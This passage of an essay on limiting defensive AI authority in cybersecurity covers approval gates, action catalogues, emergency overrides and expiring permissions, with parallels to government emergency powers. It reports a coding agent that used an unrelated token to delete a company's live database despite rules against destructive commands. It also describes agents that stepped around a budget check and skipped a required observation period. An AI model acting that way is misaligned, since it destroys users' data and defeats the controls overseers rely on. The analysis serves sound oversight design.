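| Veto only | None of the AI's own; it can only block other people's | Stopping an engineer's change to the website |
| Playbook only | P | Taking the site offline or switching on a stored filter |
| Synthesis behind a gate | G | Any new filter that meets the specification |
| Open authority | U | Anything from a new filter to deleting the customer database |

A small set of options can be more dangerous than a large one. The shop's playbook may have only three entries, but one of them closes the shop. G contains an enormous number of filters, but none can reject more than 0.1% of the recorded legitimate requests if the gate enforces that cap. An AI with only a veto can also do harm, because blocking every repair leaves the flaw open.

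G is only as narrow as the specification makes it. A loose specification allows even the filter that blocks every customer, and if drafts could also be any command, G would be nearly as large as U.

*SHIELDS* (2026) describes a system with a loose gate of this kind. An AI that secures operating systems can run commands and change files on the machine it is repairing. A second model scores each proposed fix from 1 to 10 for its effect on security and lists concerns. A third considers side effects such as service disruption, then recommends approving the fix, rolling it back or investigating. These checks are sensible, but they depend on the models' judgement, so nobody can predict exactly which commands the models would approve.

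The system allows three attempts at each problem by default, and repeated attempts also widen the AI's authority. If a gate wrongly approves 5% of bad drafts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three bad drafts gets through is

1 − 0.95³ = 14%.

If a check wrongly passes 5% of bad drafts, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 20 bad drafts is 64%. A fast AI could submit 20 drafts within minutes, so the check should cap the number of attempts and then call a person.

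### Small changes that add up

Suppose the gate approves 100 filters during a long attack, and each rejects 0.1% of legitimate requests. Let Rᵢ be the legitimate requests that filter i rejects and L the shop's recording of legitimate traffic. The share that all the filters reject together is

(number of requests in R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ R₁₀₀) ÷ (number of requests in L).

The combined rejection rate is 0.1% if every filter rejects the same requests, and 10% if they all reject different ones. The gate should therefore test each new filter together with those already running, and apply the cap to the total. Expired filters no longer count towards this total, but the shop does not recover the orders it lost because of them, so it needs a second running total for lasting harm.

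An AI can also stay within a budget by splitting a large change into steps that use less of it. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) let AI agents choose settings for Microsoft Defender, a widely used security product. Each change used part of a budget of 0.66 per round. Switching a rule straight from off to blocking used 0.33, while switching it from off to logging used 0.02 and from logging to blocking another 0.20. The two-step route used less because Microsoft advises logging for 30 days before blocking. In one trial, an agent set a rule to log and then made it block in the next round, using 0.22 in total. A round takes roughly one to two hours, so the agent used less of its budget without doing the 30 days of observation. The experiment took place in a laboratory and the early switch harmed nobody, but a real gate would have to check the waiting period as well as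 the budget.

### Actions that never reach the gate

If C is the set of actions the AI can take without going through the gate, the AI's real authority is G ∪ C. The gate has no effect on C, however strict it is.

Some actions end up in C because someone considers them minor, as Cloudflare's engineers did when they switched off a testing tool. *Autonomous AI-based Cybersecurity Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a system that sends a repair plan to a human expert if it classes the equipment as business-critical. In its example, the expert checks that isolating part of a network, updating a controller's firmware and restarting it will not interrupt the power supply. If the system had classed the controller as unimportant, the plan might have gone ahead without that check. People who know the equipment should therefore assign these classes before an attack, and the gate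 should treat anything unclassified as important.

Other actions end up in C because the AI has access to a password or token that allows more than its task requires. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The company was not under attack. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, it had a problem with its login details and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume.

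The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave full access to his account at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent's instructions included rules against destructive commands, but it sent a single command that, within nine seconds, deleted the database and the backups stored with it.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the missing data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April post in which Crane confirmed the recovery.

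Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputed this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed, but he conceded that customers could not easily tell which kind to choose. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but the agent's command went through an older route that deleted data immediately. A Railway employee described the same gap in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about storage that another customer lost on 13 April. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route.

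Withholding the password removes an action from C, which a written rule does not do. The shop's AI could submit drafts without having any access to the live site. A small separate program that can only install and remove filters would then apply the drafts the gate approved. The co-founder of Mondoo similarly argues in TechRadar that an agent assigned to a test environment should never receive credentials for the live one. An undo period is a useful second protection, though not against data theft.

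A different automatic system may also act outside the gate. In Prinos and Brush's experiments, the rules that the agents chose accounted for 1.8% of the recorded blocks with one language model and 0.7% with another. The rest came from a part of Microsoft Defender that the researchers had left at its default setting of full automation. In tests before the agents had changed anything, it made 111 blocks on 18 May and 991 on 20 May with the same settings. A company can therefore limit one AI carefully while another has much wider authority on the same network.

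### Does fast defence need broad authority?

Attackers can act without approval. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Cyber Institute point out that one person can launch automated attacks with little infrastructure, while automated defence requires extensive integration, checking and coordination. They expect attacks to advance as fast as a language model can write. Supporters of broad autonomy conclude that a defender who stops to ask for approval will lose.

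Dotterrer and colleagues do not go that far, but they warn of a "control deficit", a widening gap between what AI agents can do and people's ability to control them. In practice, defenders have been cautious. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) depicts a chain of defensive AI agents in which people still oversee high-impact decisions.

The need for speed is a good reason not to make a person approve every action, but a much weaker reason to remove the automatic check, which can be fast. Vigilante, a system for stopping worms, verified an alert about the Slammer worm in 10 milliseconds. The better argument for giving the AI broad authority is that an unfamiliar attack may need a response that nobody thought to permit.

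### A catalogue of approved actions

A catalogue is a playbook from which an AI may choose and combine entries. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) approach the design by asking which of a model's outputs may change a system and which the defender must reject. The security company Horizon3.ai has made the strongest claims for a catalogue. In *Horizon3 Announces Breakthrough Research Making Autonomous AI Cyber Defense Safe to Deploy* (2026), it says it validated its design on 161 organisations.

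In *Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026), a language model sets policies for software that watches computers for attacks and can block them. Conventional programs, not the model, calculate an attacker's best response to each policy. The model then chooses a policy, and the interface accepts only policies from a catalogue.

The researchers used 282 attack graphs, which map the routes an attacker could take through a real company's network. In a test on recorded attack and defence data, Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the attacker's expected gain by 59% compared with a simple program that always chose the best immediate step. The result was the same in all 40 runs. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found worse defences but also stayed within the catalogue.

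According to another company page, *Autonomous AI Cyber Defense You Can Trust in Production*, the tests used data derived from earlier penetration tests, in which a company pays for a simulated attack on its own network. The 161 organisations therefore do not appear to have taken part in a live trial. Horizon3.ai also has an interest in the result, because its product NodeZero uses the design and its chief executive co-wrote the paper. The announcement adds that the AI never proposed an action outside the catalogue in more than 420 deployments. This is mainly evidence that the interface works, since it exists to prevent such actions.

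The paper includes a proof, checked in Lean, that the system remains stable under attack. But the proof assumes that the attacker also chooses from a fixed catalogue, so it does not cover attacks outside it.

Approved actions can also do harm. The catalogue in Prinos and Brush's later experiments had 26 settings, most of which could block, log or stay off. That allows up to 3²⁶ (about 2.5 trillion) combinations, far too many to test. One rule, meant to stop password theft, fired mostly on harmless Windows processes. The gate checked that each set of changes stayed within the budget, did not increase the attacker's expected gain and came from the catalogue. It did not measure how much legitimate activity a rule blocked.

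A catalogue's main weakness against a new attack is that it may not include the action needed. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes an early system with three actions: restricting an account, isolating a device and stopping a virtual machine. In tests on past alerts, it scored 0.99 out of 1 for choosing among them. In use, it covered an average of only 62% of cases, partly because some alerts did not fit any of the three. Microsoft planned to add more actions, but someone has to write and check each one. Dotterrer and colleagues note that adding an action to many AI defenders trained by trial and error also requires changing their architecture.

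Against PHP2Shell, a catalogue could have let the shop go offline or switch on a broad filter. Drafting a new defence during the attack might have produced a specific filter that let the shop reopen before PHP's developers released their fix. The shop could also require the AI to try the catalogue first and draft something new only if no entry worked, so that it would rarely use its wider authority.

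### When the gate rejects every useful draft

The strongest objection to this design is that it may fail in the worst crisis. Suppose the only filter that stops an attack also rejects 2% of legitimate orders, 20 times the cap. The gate would correctly reject that filter, even if the shop's managers would accept the loss to reopen. Avoiding bad actions also does not guarantee success. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a design for industrial equipment, a simulator tests each action the AI proposes. The system carried out no physically invalid actions, but it prevented only five breaches, a third of the total.

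The people in charge will then be tempted to bypass the gate. They should remember that a rejected draft is more likely than others to be bad. Suppose 5% of all drafts are bad, and the gate rejects 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The share of rejected drafts that are bad is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%.

The shop can refuse the draft and wait for a better one, escalate it to named people who may grant an exception, or use an emergency override to deploy it at once. If no option passes its gate, Prinos and Brush's system refuses to deploy anything and the experiment stops.

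The table uses the earlier invented figures, in which a bad draft causes a loss of 500 units and an hour-long human investigation catches 80% of bad drafts. It assumes that an acceptable draft would otherwise take two hours, and it leaves out the time to replace a bad one.

| Response to a rejected draft | Expected cost if staying offline costs 1 unit a minute | The same, at 5 units a minute |
|---|---|---|
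| Refuse and wait two hours | 120 | 600 |
| Escalate for an hour | 92 | 332 |
| Override immediately | 160 | 160 |

If being offline loses the shop one unit a minute, escalation leads to the smallest total loss, but above about 2.1 units a minute the override leads to a smaller loss than escalation. Refusing is better than either if the AI can produce an acceptable draft soon enough, which means within 92 minutes at one unit a minute. An ambulance dispatch service might need the override much sooner than the shop.

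Hospitals have a similar arrangement called "break the glass". A doctor can open a patient's record without the usual permission, and the system records who did it and why. An override for countermeasures drafted by AI could follow the same principle, though there is little evidence about how well it would work. A person, never the AI, would select one draft and one limit to relax, such as the cap on rejected orders. The gate would still enforce all the other limits, and the draft would expire after a set time. Some limits should have no override, including the bans on reading the customer database and editing the gate.

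Without such an option, a desperate engineer might give the AI an administrator's password, which would expand its authority from G to U. But an attacker who knows about the override could try to create a crisis so that the shop uses it to approve a harmful filter. The log should therefore be on a system that neither the AI nor the person using the override can edit. A log alone cannot stop a bad filter, so the system should also phone a second person immediately, while there is still time to withdraw the filter.

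## Do emergency powers to write defences become permanent?

An emergency override covers a single draft, but the AI's ordinary permission to write filters doesn't expire on its own. Suppose the online shop grants that permission during the PHP2Shell attacks and plans to withdraw it once every server has the official patch. A year later, the AI may still be drafting filters, some of the October filters may still be running, and the cap on rejected orders may still be at the looser level that managers allowed during the attack. If nobody decided to continue any of this, premise 6 has failed.

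There is little research on what happens to such permissions over several years. Governments have a much longer record with temporary powers, and the best-known argument about that record is pessimistic.

### Higgs's ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that national emergencies explain much of the growth of the US government in the twentieth century. His argument runs roughly as follows:

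1. In a war, depression or other emergency, the public wants the government to do something.
2. The government quickly takes on new powers, staff and spending.
3. When the threat fades, it gives some of them up.
4. It keeps others, because the new agencies and laws still exist, some people benefit from them, and the public has become used to them.
5. Growth continues from this higher level until the next emergency adds to it.

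In a 2011 interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), Higgs said that government shrinks after a crisis, but not to the level it would have reached without one. The F. A. Hayek Program, a research group at George Mason University, notes that in his account government growth depends on people's ideas about the proper role of government as well as on a crisis. The Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* emphasizes how opportunists inside and outside government pursue their own aims at each stage.

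Let P be the government's size at the peak of the crisis, A its size afterwards and W the size it would have reached without the crisis. The ratchet argument claims that

W < A < P.

A larger government after a crisis doesn't prove that the crisis caused the growth, because the government may have been growing anyway, and nobody can observe how large it would have become without the crisis. US federal spending rose from about 2% of the economy before the First World War to more than 20% in 1919, then fell to about 3% by the mid-1920s. Spending stayed above its prewar level, which fits Higgs's argument that crises leave government larger, but more than nine-tenths of the increase disappeared. Part of what remained was interest on war debt and payments to veterans, which gave the government no new authority. Critics also object that Higgs's political views shaped his explanation and that he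 neglected rival ones.

### Emergencies that expire every year

The United States has tried making national emergencies expire automatically. The journalist Becky Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared over the banking crisis in 1933. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which makes an emergency lapse after a year unless the president renews it.

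Presidents usually renew emergencies. There were 31 in force in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019), 38 in February 2021 (Federation of American Scientists, 2021) and 48 in early 2026, according to the title of The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. Renewing them takes little effort. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) found four renewals in the official record of a November day when the House of Representatives met for two minutes.

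*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that the act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote that did not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs two-thirds majorities to overcome a veto. The annual deadline remains, but a president who wants to keep the power can renew it.

Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on counter-terrorism sanctions from 2001. She wrote that nobody had decided they should be permanent, but that letting them lapse was "unthinkable" and reopening them "problematic".

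Many declared emergencies have ended, however. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists all 91 declarations up to June 2026. Presidents revoked 32 of them, Congress ended one, and five appear to have lapsed because nobody renewed them, for a total of 38, or about 42%. Some of these endings changed little, since at least five of the emergencies were followed by new ones on much the same subject. President Trump also revived two in 2025, over the southern border and the International Criminal Court.

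| Emergency | Declared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina (wage rules) | September 2005 | The president revoked it after eight weeks |
| H1N1 flu | October 2009 | Nobody renewed it |
| Covid-19 | March 2020 | Congress ended it in April 2023 |
| Iraq | May 2003 | A 2014 order ended the original provisions but kept the emergency, which the president renewed in May 2026 |
| September 11 attacks | September 2001 | The president renewed it for the 25th year in 2026 |
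| Malicious cyber activity | April 2015 | The president renewed it in March 2026 |

In these examples, only the emergencies with a visible end, such as a hurricane or a pandemic, stopped. Hostile people rarely stop for good, so an AI's emergency powers to defend against them are more like the emergencies in the last two rows. However, most of the long-lived emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals. Presidents may be renewing them deliberately, because sanctions are useful and the emergency is their legal basis.

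### Emergencies and democratic decline

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if a democracy normally had a 5% chance of eroding in a given year, the chance under a state of emergency would be about 8%.

The study does not establish that emergency powers cause the decline. A war or an attempted coup can both lead to a state of emergency and weaken a democracy. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to help do it. The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid decline to 2010, a decade before its parliament let the government rule by decree during Covid. Lührmann and Rooney compare states of emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness as well as making it worse.

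*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that about 90% of constitutions provide for emergency powers, so having them on paper explains very little about whether they become permanent. Some countries have also restricted these powers after using them. Indira Gandhi's government in India declared an emergency in 1975 and jailed many of its opponents. The emergency ended in March 1977 after she lost an election, and parliament amended the constitution the following year to make another emergency harder to declare.

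None of this research is about software, so it cannot predict how often a company will leave an AI's emergency permission in place after an attack. It is more useful for identifying what might cause a company to do so.

### Why an AI's permission might last

An engineer who spends a year approving filters without writing any will probably get worse at writing them. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. Other changes between the two periods may have contributed to the drop.

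The loss of skill may be greatest in diagnosis. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their manual flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and recognising failed instruments. Working out what an attacker is doing is probably more like recognising a failed instrument than flying by hand.

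The AI's permission to write defences becomes harder to withdraw as engineers lose practice. In the first month, the shop could go back to engineers who can write a filter in an evening, as R-fx Networks' engineers did for cPanel. After two years, going back would be riskier, so the argument for renewing the permission would be stronger even if the AI had not improved.

The records will also make the AI look more useful than the gate. Suppose the AI drafts 40 filters in a year and the gate rejects four. The log shows 36 filters that went live and four delays. It does not show the customers whom the four rejected filters would have blocked, because those filters never ran. It also does not show which attacks would have failed without a filter. A manager who reads the log may reasonably conclude that the gate is too strict.

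People may also begin to call smaller problems emergencies. The Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted by Diamond). An analysis in The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven national emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and early 2025. The Brennan Center lists 11 for the following year or so, all declared by one president, so the jump may owe more to his approach than to a gradual change in standards. At the shop, if a normal change to the website needs three days of approvals and an emergency filter needs ten minutes, engineers would be tempted to describe a routine problem as an attack.

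Finally, the emergency may never end, because attacks keep coming. Suppose the AI may draft filters for T hours after each alarm, and each new alarm restarts the clock. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of r per hour, the share of the time in which the AI holds this authority is

1 − e^(−rT).

In the earlier example, the shop had about 1.9 alarms per 1,000 hours, counting real attacks and ordinary mistakes. The last column adds 20 alarms that an attacker fakes.

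| How long the authority lasts after an alarm | Share of time in force | The same, with faked alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.8% | 8% |
| 2 days | 9% | 65% |
| 30 days | 75% | Almost 100% |
| 1 year | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With a one-year limit like the one in the 1976 act, a shop with about two alarms every six weeks would almost always be in an emergency. The length of the grant therefore matters much more than whether it has an end date.

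### What is different about software

A legal deadline only works if people act on it. One of the emergencies behind US sanctions on Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018, according to the Brennan Center, because the previous renewal had come early and the next one came more than a year later. The late notice continued the emergency anyway. A software credential with an expiry time stops working then, whether or not anyone notices.

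Some defences already expire automatically. Fail2ban, a free program for Linux servers, blocks an internet address after repeated failed logins and by default unblocks it after ten minutes.

The shop can also record every draft and test the rejected ones later. It could run each of the four rejected filters in a sandbox against recorded orders and count the customers each would have blocked. This would correct much of the bias in the log. A government cannot test its emergency powers this way, because it cannot rerun a year without them.

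In Higgs's account, government departments helped keep emergency powers in place. An AI that drafts filters doesn't need a department, but the company that sells it and the manager who bought it both have reasons to recommend renewal.

People still leave old filters in place despite these advantages. Network operators used to block unassigned internet addresses because attackers often faked them. In 2002, the North American address registry began handing out addresses that started with 69, and many operators did not update their filters. Legitimate users of the new addresses could not reach those networks, sometimes for months.

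An old filter can still prove useful, though. Comcast, a large US internet provider, has for years blocked a channel called port 445 on home connections, and its public explanation mentions worms from 2001 and 2004. In 2017, the WannaCry worm spread through the same port. Removing the block just because the original worms had faded would have been a mistake.

In January 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA formally closed ten emergency directives issued from 2019 to 2024. Emergency directives require civilian government agencies to take urgent steps, such as patching a flaw under attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews* reports that a review found the agencies had either completed the work or now had to do it under a standing directive on flaws that attackers are known to exploit. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*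 adds that CISA had never closed so many at once.

This partly supports the ratchet argument, because the oldest directives stayed open for more than six years and some of the requirements became permanent. But CISA moved those requirements into a general rule after a review. The shop might also decide after an attack that it wants an AI to draft filters all the time. Premise 6 allows this if the managers choose it deliberately and keep the gate.

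### Expiry dates and rising majorities

The easiest remedy is for the AI's permission to expire after a few hours or days, but this does little good if renewal is automatic. In May 2025, the US Energy Department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open for 90 days because of an energy emergency, then issued new orders when that one ran out. Grist's *Trump vowed to stop an 'energy emergency.'* puts the net cost to electricity customers at almost $300 million. At the shop, an engineer tired of renewing the permission by hand could write a script to do it every night. The software should refuse renewals from a script and require whoever renews the permission to state what has changed.

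Permissions can also expire at a bad moment. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in Britain for most of a day. The shop needs a warning before the AI's permission runs out, and a holding action to fall back on if it runs out during an attack.

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter kind of renewal in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). Under his plan, a president could act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. The legislature could then extend the emergency for two months by a simple majority, but each further two months would need more support, up to 80%. An emergency power would continue if most people still thought it necessary, but would probably lapse if it had become merely convenient.

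| Extension | Majority needed | Votes in a legislature of 100 | Votes on a panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | More than half | 51 | 3 |
| Second | 60% | 60 | 3 |
| Third | 70% | 70 | 4 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 80 | 4 |

One problem with using this in a company is that the rising percentages amount to only one extra vote on a panel of five, as the last column shows. The shop could get a similar effect by requiring approval from more senior people each time, or by shortening each extension.

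Ackerman's rule also lets a small minority end a power that is still needed. After six months of real attacks, two of the five panel members could take away the AI's permission. A government can also avoid such a rule by using a different law. South Africa's constitution requires a 60% majority to keep extending a state of emergency. During Covid, the government instead used a disaster law that let a minister extend the measures month by month, which continued for about two years. Similarly, an engineer could give the AI a password meant for routine maintenance instead of asking for emergency authority.

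### Review after the attack

Someone other than the team that asked for the power should decide whether to renew it. Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) argues for limits of this kind on US presidents. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) lists the main proposals as short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by courts.

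Outside review sometimes works. Diamond describes how the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under emergency powers, but adds that courts often decline to judge whether an emergency exists. Congress is supposed to review each emergency every six months, but Truthout notes that earlier reports found no evidence that it had done so properly.

At the shop, the reviewer might be the finance director or an outside auditor, who would depend on the security team for most of the facts. The reviewer would also have more reason to renew than to refuse, because people will remember a refusal if an attack follows, while a needless renewal may never cause visible trouble. It would help if the security team had to supply the same evidence at each review, including the tests of rejected drafts and the number of customers the filters had blocked.

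Filters the AI has already written stay in place after its permission ends, so each one should expire too unless someone approves it again after the attack, when there is time to read it. Suppose the AI drafts ten filters a month and the staff have time to review four. If filters stay until someone removes them, between 72 and 120 will remain after a year, depending on how many the staff remove. With automatic expiry, at most 48 will remain, and a person will have examined each one.

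The danger is that staff will approve the whole list at once to save time, much as users of Claude Code approve most commands. The opposite mistake is to let a filter lapse before the flaw behind it is fixed. A reviewer should first check whether the server has the official patch. If it does not, the filter may have become an excuse for putting off the repair, and the shop should extend the filter only until a fixed date for installing the patch.

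### Practising without the AI

Regular drills without the AI can slow the loss of skill. Once a month, one engineer could be given a captured attack on a copy of the shop, then diagnose it, choose a holding action and write a filter by hand. With six engineers, each would get two turns a year. That may be too few, since people who learn resuscitation start to lose the skill within three to six months. More frequent drills would take time from other work. The shop may need these skills in a real attack if its AI refuses to help, as commercial models did at Hugging Face.

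Predictable drills are easy to pass. An engineer who knows the date and recognises last year's attack practises following a script. Drills should sometimes include an unfamiliar flaw, misleading logs or a server that is merely slow. They should also use whoever is on duty, because a specially chosen team will perform better than the one called in the middle of the night.

The managers should see the results before they vote on renewal. If the engineers cannot contain the practice attack in time, withdrawing the AI immediately would be dangerous. The shop could instead renew the AI's permission for a short period, train the engineers during that time, and run another drill before the next vote.
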